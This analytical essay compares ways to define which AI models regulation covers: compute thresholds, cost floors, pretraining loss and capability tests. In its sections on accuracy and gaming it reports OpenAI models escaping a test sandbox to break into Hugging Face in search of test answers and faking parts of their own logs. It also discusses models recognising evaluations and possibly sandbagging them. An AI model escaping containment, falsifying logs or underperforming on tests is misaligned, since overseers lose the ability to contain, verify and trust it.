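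In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation argued that the current thresholds based on operation counts have no strong technical basis. It called for Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies on testing AI models, define which models the rules cover. That body would consult the private sector, base the definition on the capabilities relevant to mass casualties and very large losses, and update it regularly.

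Having a technical body write the test makes sense, because it can revise a test much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But the proposal does not specify what the test would be. It also does not specify which developers must take it, so the law would still need a first filter, such as training compute, to exempt start-ups with harmless models.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can also be used to measure a model's general ability before anyone has turned it into a finished product. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. For each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better prediction means lower loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity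 of about 2, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in November that laboratories use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on a loss that none would go below until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know which ones.

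Pachocki's limits are voluntary pacing limits for laboratories, not legal triggers, which determine which developers have duties. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build systems above a given level of capability. A legislature could still adopt the same measure, loss, as a trigger. One clear advantage over an operation count is that loss improves when developers find better pretraining algorithms, even if they use no more computing. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right metric.

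Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses everything that happens after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Faisal gives the figures:

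| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

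*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, measured how quickly openly available reasoning models improve when perplexity stays the same. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the open frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the closed models of the leading companies. If it did, and the frontier rose 14 points a year, a model just outside a fixed loss threshold would gain about 7 points a year. That is slower than the frontier, but a law using the threshold would still exempt increasingly capable models.

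Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. He argued that a laboratory could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case: a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of a zero probability is unbounded. A subtler change would be to have the model give a probability of one in a billion to tokens that make up a thousandth of the text. This would raise its loss by about 0.02, which is as large as the whole range in which Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities.

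The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and 凤凰网科技 reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's response, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. A legal trigger that imposed only disclosure duties would create weaker forms of these incentives, because a company could cross the threshold and accept the duties.

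A separate problem, which Pachocki also acknowledged, is that companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts for all the leading companies.

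Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on loss as one part of a wider regime. They would want technical auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and possibly to train a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the laboratories to check the results. A government using loss as a trigger would need auditors with similar access, whereas it could check an operation count largely from the records of the company that rented out the chips.

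## Where the approaches part: accuracy, gaming and legal certainty

A trigger can pick out the wrong models, be open to manipulation by developers, or leave them unsure whether the law applies. Operation counts, dollar floors and capability tests each have all three problems, but in different ways. The evidence on accuracy improved in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed how little computing power many of its models had used.

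### Accuracy

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, set out the main objection to operation counts in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024. Computing costs money, so a developer that finds a way to train the same model with half as much will nearly always take it, even without a law. A legal threshold adds to that incentive. Ball contrasts this with American banking law, which treats banks differently according to the capital they hold. Those rules also distort behaviour, but banks generally want to grow.

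Ball expected this pressure to economise from both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls economise because they have few chips, and the largest companies do so because a tiny gain in efficiency can save them millions of dollars. One example was an openly available model from Cohere, which by Ball's figures outperformed the year-old original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

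On this view, a compute threshold fails whether legislators raise it or leave it fixed. If they keep raising it to follow the best models, the law covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same ability with much less computing. If they leave it at 10^26 operations, cheaper chips eventually bring much of the industry under the law. Ball would have kept reporting duties for the largest runs and otherwise relied on existing law and better testing standards.

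The argument about efficiency has held up better than the prediction about coverage, since only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by mid-2026. Ball also thought a law covering only the largest companies would add little, because they already took safety seriously. That view is harder to defend after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

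*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 / 6^2, or about 3 × 10^24, two years later. A dollar floor has the same problem, because the cost of a run is the number of operations times the price per operation. The table starts with a $100 million run, and its last column also assumes that the price per operation falls by 30% a year.

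| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost at constant chip prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million | $12 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |

These figures are rough, and an average rate is a poor guide to how fast any one developer improves. Defenders of using compute as a first filter can also reply that all developers become more efficient at a similar pace. The largest training runs would then still produce the best models, and legislators would only need to adjust the threshold.

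That reply works only if developers have similar methods, and Anthropic believes they do not. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used to train Claude. According to McCandlish, most of the 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, some far fewer, and some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier. McCandlish cannot see competitors' figures but thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If so, a threshold at 10^26 could cover a competitor's weaker model and exempt a stronger Claude model.

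The low totals include later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish that they count reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the best models but misses some of those just behind them. Anthropic would remain a covered developer, but the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to its smaller models.

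McCandlish also argues that reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold is why the law did not cover a mid-2026 incident. OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead attributes the gap to SB 53's reporting rules. The law requires developers to report incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reports the state's view that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

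Both explanations could be true, since an incident must both involve a covered model and count as reportable. But if KQED is right, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report the incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill gave the state several ways to trigger it. The definition of a covered model would not have been one of the wider triggers, since in mid-2026 it would still have required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. The state agency could not have changed the compute threshold until 2027.

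California's response focuses on companies' duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after, by its count, dozens of recent escapes from testing environments. The report recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and baseline standards for all AI companies. Wider reporting would directly address the cause KQED gave, and standards for every company would make the training threshold less important.

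According to IT之家, Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most others and considers that reasonable. The lower threshold is practical because companies that sell in Europe already have to track it. But at sixfold a year, progress would offset the tenfold cut in only about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 is about 1.3 years). The lower threshold would also have missed DeepSeek-V3, which used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

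A company's total spending can be far larger than the cost of training a single model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, the illustrative run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A trigger based on total spending would easily have covered Anthropic, but a regulator could not have used it to identify which model to worry about.

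Capability tests should do better here, since they ignore how a developer reached a given ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure general ability well. A degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but no AI scale has points of equal size, and every available measure tracks something related to ability rather than ability itself. This matters less for a fixed legal threshold, because the regulator only needs to sort models into those above and those below it. It matters more for a threshold set 14 points behind the best model, because those points must mean roughly the same thing from year to year.

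Capabilities are also getting harder to measure as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded this about the abilities that matter for AI research.

A regulator could settle much of the dispute if it had the training compute of leading models from several companies and their results on the same tests of dangerous capabilities. It could then count how many worrying models fall below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations and how many harmless ones fall above it. Anthropic has disclosed a little of this data and accepts that doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but the large laboratories usually keep their compute totals secret.

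### Gaming

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, sought to define which uses of computing a slowdown should restrict. Two of their requirements also suit legal triggers, though they were not writing about those. The definition should keep working when companies relabel what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements. A narrower definition spares harmless activity, but it also lets companies argue about what it covers.

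Under a dollar-cost trigger, the developer has to choose a price for computing, decide where one training run ends and the next begins, and decide how to account for a stronger model whose outputs it trained on. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have made every assumption in its own favour without saying anything plainly false.

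A developer could also gain room under a cost threshold by changing number formats. Nesov notes that older chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast. On Rubin chips, the same number of operations could therefore cost less than a quarter as much in 8-bit. A developer may have good engineering reasons for using 8-bit, so an auditor could not treat the choice as evidence of evasion.

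A developer's use of favourable prices to lower its reported training cost is the easiest problem for an auditor to find. The auditor can recalculate the cost from invoices and published rental rates, and a legislature could remove most of the developer's discretion by specifying the price index. Splitting one training run into several also leaves records, because each stage starts from a saved copy of the model. Operation counts are also vulnerable to splitting, but the American state laws add a developer's later training to the original run, so the developer gains little unless another company does part of the work.

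Distillation is harder to trace. Within one company, records should show which model produced the training data. If a developer trained on the output of a competitor's model, the competitor may hold much of the evidence. This matters because neither operation counts nor dollar floors normally include the computing that went into the stronger model that produced the data.

Outside records would help with all of these. CSIS points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power. Those companies could have given the state a second account of a large training run. Under the current laws, a regulator who doubts a developer's figure has to look for another source.

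A capability trigger gives developers a reason to want low scores. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, takes skill and money, and a half-hearted effort produces a low score without anyone falsifying a result. Training a model for a particular test can also make its score a poor guide to its ability elsewhere. Both can happen without bad faith; for example, a company with a deadline may stop testing once the result looks acceptable.

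Thorough elicitation has its own risks, as the Hugging Face incident showed. KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off its safety filters to measure accurately how well its models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that connected them to outside software libraries, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. A law with a capability trigger would require more tests of this kind, so it would probably also need rules for containing them.

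Capability tests can also mislead regulators if a model recognises them and underperforms. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and a model that suspects a test does not necessarily underperform on it. But a regulator would need some way to rule out underperformance before relying on a low score.

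Auditors can detect weak elicitation if they have full access to the model and enough time to run their own tests. If they score the model much higher than the developer did, that is good evidence that the developer did not try hard enough. Private test questions can similarly expose training aimed at public ones. Deliberate underperformance by the model is the hardest to detect, because auditors may get the same low score as the developer. Activity logs may not settle the question either. Mission Local reports that in the Hugging Face case, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs.

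Even an auditor with access to internal evidence may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but it noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a legal trigger depended on such an assessment, competitors could not easily check that the auditor had treated every developer alike.

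Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators would be well placed to check both training records and elicitation. Their work could also show how serious gaming is. If outside teams repeatedly tested the same models as the developers and got similar scores, legislators could simply allow a small margin for error. Large and irregular gaps between the scores would be a strong reason not to let developers' own tests decide whether the law applies.

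### Legal certainty

| Trigger | When a developer can know | Who decides first | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count | Before training | The developer | Which operations belong to the model |
| Dollar cost | When training starts | The developer | Which price to use |
| Capability test | After training, and again after upgrades | Whoever runs the test | Whether the test brought out the model's full ability |

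An operation count is the earliest way to tell whether a model is covered, but the result can change. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later adds 10% more training to improve it. The total rises to 1.045 × 10^26, which crosses the threshold under the state laws' cumulative count, possibly after the model's release. A careful developer can plan for this because it controls how much training it adds.

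The word "reasonably" in SB 1047 would have made the dollar threshold vaguer but more forgiving. A developer who estimated $95 million in good faith would have had a decent defence even if the state's expert estimated $105 million. The state would have borne most of the uncertainty, because it would have had to show that the developer's estimate was unreasonable, not merely wrong.

With a capability test, a company may commit money to a training run before it knows which legal duties will apply. It could forecast the score, but the law would then need a rule for honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

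California's legislators partly avoided this difficulty. Under the California Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53, training compute still determined whether the law applied to a model, but developers had to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. A disagreement over a test result would therefore affect what a developer had to do about a model, but not whether the law covered it.

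Developers also have different ways to contest a decision under SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Under SB 53 they apply the definition themselves, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they get it wrong, so a serious dispute would probably end up in court. The EU AI Act has an administrative procedure under Article 52. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

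The power to update the threshold involves a similar choice between stability and speed. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that power among the concessions to opponents, along with the exclusion of models below the compute threshold. There was a reasonable case for removing it, since the same office would have both written the definition and prosecuted companies under it. But under the bill as the analysis describes it, the Department of Technology has only an advisory role, so any change has to go through the legislature.

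Turning a recommendation into law can take a year or more. If the department recommends a lower threshold on January 1, 2027, and legislators pass it that autumn, an ordinary California statute would take effect in January 2028. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that required 10^26 operations at the time of the recommendation would require about 1.7 × 10^25 when the law took effect.

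The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament or the Council of member states can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Six months of progress at the same rate reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 2.4. The Commission also needs time to draft the change, but it should still be able to act faster than California. As a result, developers in Europe have less assurance that a threshold they planned around will still apply when training ends.

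SB 1047 took a middle course: a state agency would have set the operation count from 2027. If the agency had not done so by then, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did, so developers would always have had a rule. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) include which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

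A regulator could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by giving developers a binding answer before training, as tax authorities do with advance rulings. This would work well for an operation count and tolerably for a dollar cost, if the developer kept to the plan it submitted. For a capability trigger, the regulator could approve the test and the passing score in advance, but the developer would still have to train the model to learn the result.
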